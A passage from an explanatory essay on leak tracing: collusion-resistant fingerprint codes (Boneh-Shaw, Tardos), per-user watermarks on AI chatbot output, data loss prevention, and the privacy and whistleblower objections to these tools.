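| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
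|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luis | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mara | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Kim and Mara compare copies. Their copies differ throughout blocks 1 and 2, but the places from the two blocks are mixed together, so they can't treat the blocks differently. Whatever they choose, both blocks will have about the same proportion of 1s. Only Luis's wording changes between those blocks, so the lack of a clear change there protects him.

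The pair can't protect themselves as easily. Any 1 in block 1 must have come from Kim, because nobody else has one there. If they use only 0s wherever their copies differ, block 2 will be all 0s and block 3 all 1s. Only Mara's copy switches from 0s to 1s between those blocks, so the sender can identify her from the leaked copy. The more places each block has, the smaller the chance that the sender will blame an innocent person because of random variation.

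The basic code becomes long because its number of places grows with the cube of the number of recipients, multiplied by a logarithm. Boneh and Shaw also built a shorter code for groups of at most $c$ colluders, but its length grows with $c^4$.

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to $c^2$ and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor, for reasonable error probabilities. The length in his original scheme, as Blayer and Tassa give it, is

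$$m = 100\,c^2\left\lceil \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

Here $m$ is the number of marked places, $c$ is the largest number of colluders the code must handle, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. To limit the chance of accusing any innocent person among $n$ recipients, the sender replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/n$.

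The code works by rewarding rare coincidences:

1. For each place, the sender picks a random probability $p$ and gives each recipient wording 1 with that probability. In some places wording 1 is rare, and in others almost everyone has it.
2. After a leak, the sender looks at the places where the leaked copy has wording 1.
3. At each of those places, a recipient who also has wording 1 gains $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ points. A recipient who has wording 0 loses $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ points.
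4. The sender accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

If $p$ is 0.1, a recipient gains 3 points for having the rare wording and loses a third of a point for not having it. An innocent recipient's expected total is zero. The colluders' combined total tends to rise, because every 1 in the leaked copy at a place where their copies differ came from at least one of them. The scheme may identify only one member of the group, but identifying one is often enough to start an investigation.

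For 1,024 recipients, up to three colluders, and at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of accusing any innocent person, $\varepsilon$ is about one in a million. The formula then gives $100 \times 9 \times 14 = 12{,}600$ places, compared with ten for the simple scheme. Blayer and Tassa proved that roughly a quarter of Tardos's length is enough, partly by accepting a higher chance of catching nobody. They reason that accusing an innocent person is worse than missing a leaker, who will probably leak again. In simulations, codes a sixteenth of Tardos's length worked.

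Even a sixteenth would mean small variations in almost 800 places. A film has room for that many, but in a 3,000-word memo the sender would have to find an alternative for about one word in four without changing the meaning. Full protection against collusion is therefore unrealistic for most office documents.

### Watermarks that identify the user

An AI company could watermark each customer's text with a separate key, then test a leaked text against every key to find the one that matches. Researchers have designed watermarks that trace text to a user this way. Some build on collusion-resistant codes, because several users could mix their answers, as recipients do with copies of a document.

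Testing many keys makes false matches more likely. With the threshold of 4 from the earlier watermark example, about 32 of a million innocent users would match. Reducing the chance of any false match to 1 in 1,000 requires a threshold of about 6. An answer with the same share of favored words as that example would need about 400 unedited words to reach that threshold. A single quoted sentence would be too short to identify anyone. A company that acted on a weak match might accuse the wrong customer.

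A user watermark would also differ from a recipient-specific mark because it would identify the person who requested the text, not the person who received a copy. At the bus company, it could show that the personnel officer had asked the chatbot for the summary, but not that the depot manager had put the medical details into a briefing. To trace a leak further along the chain, somebody would have to add a new mark each time the document went to new readers.

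### Stopping a hop and tracing a leak

DLP acts before a message is passed on, so it can prevent harm, but it has to allow or block each message instantly and with little context. As contextual integrity would predict, the right decision often depends on who the recipient is and the terms on which the information is shared, and the text of the message contains neither. A rule could let the personnel officer send medical details to the depot manager but not to the rota planner. However, someone would have to write that rule, and few companies could do so for every pair of jobs.

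A recipient-specific mark needs no such judgment, but it can identify whose copy leaked only after the wrong person has read the document and the owner has obtained a copy. It prevents leaks only by deterring people who know that copies may be marked. It doesn't stop a careless sender who thinks the recipient is entitled to the document.

Neither tool would have flagged the invented football match in the West Midlands report, because a false sentence about a match contains no card number, payroll record or confidential wording.

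### Objections on behalf of employees and whistleblowers

DLP requires an employer to inspect what its staff write, and AI assistants greatly increase the amount of that writing. Some of it may be personal. An employee might, for example, ask a chatbot how to tell a manager about an illness. Microsoft says its products store prompts and responses in users' mailboxes, where authorized investigators can search and export them. Its compliance tools can look for harassment and threats as well as leaked data, so a company that buys them for one purpose can easily start using them for another.

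To protect privacy, Microsoft replaces names with pseudonyms and restricts which staff can see what. This protects people from a curious analyst, but less from an employer determined to identify someone. A company can also reduce the intrusion by having software warn the sender without showing the message to anyone else. False alarms increase the intrusion. If reviewers open all 999 messages wrongly flagged each day in the earlier example, they will read about 250,000 innocent messages in a working year.

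Whistleblowers face a greater danger. Someone who sends a regulator evidence of wrongdoing may trigger a DLP rule that blocks the message and alerts the managers it concerns. A recipient-specific mark can expose a source after a newspaper publishes the document. If every member of Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group had received a marked copy of the police report, the force might have been able to identify whoever leaked it, even though the leak helped expose false claims.

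Employers can fairly reply that the same leak revealed intelligence that should have stayed secret, and that they can't let each employee decide which confidential documents to release. They can also point to official reporting channels, though that argument is weaker when reports go back to the people who made the mistake. Journalists can protect a source by paraphrasing the document instead of printing it, but then readers can't check the original wording, and a distinctive fact may still identify the source.

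Some safeguards would reduce the risk to whistleblowers while letting organizations keep the tools. Data loss prevention rules can exempt messages to regulators and keep them out of the ordinary logs. An organization could also give the list of who received each marked copy to an outside lawyer or inspector, who would consult it only after deciding that the leak was not legally protected whistleblowing. Managers could not then use the marks just to find out who had embarrassed them.
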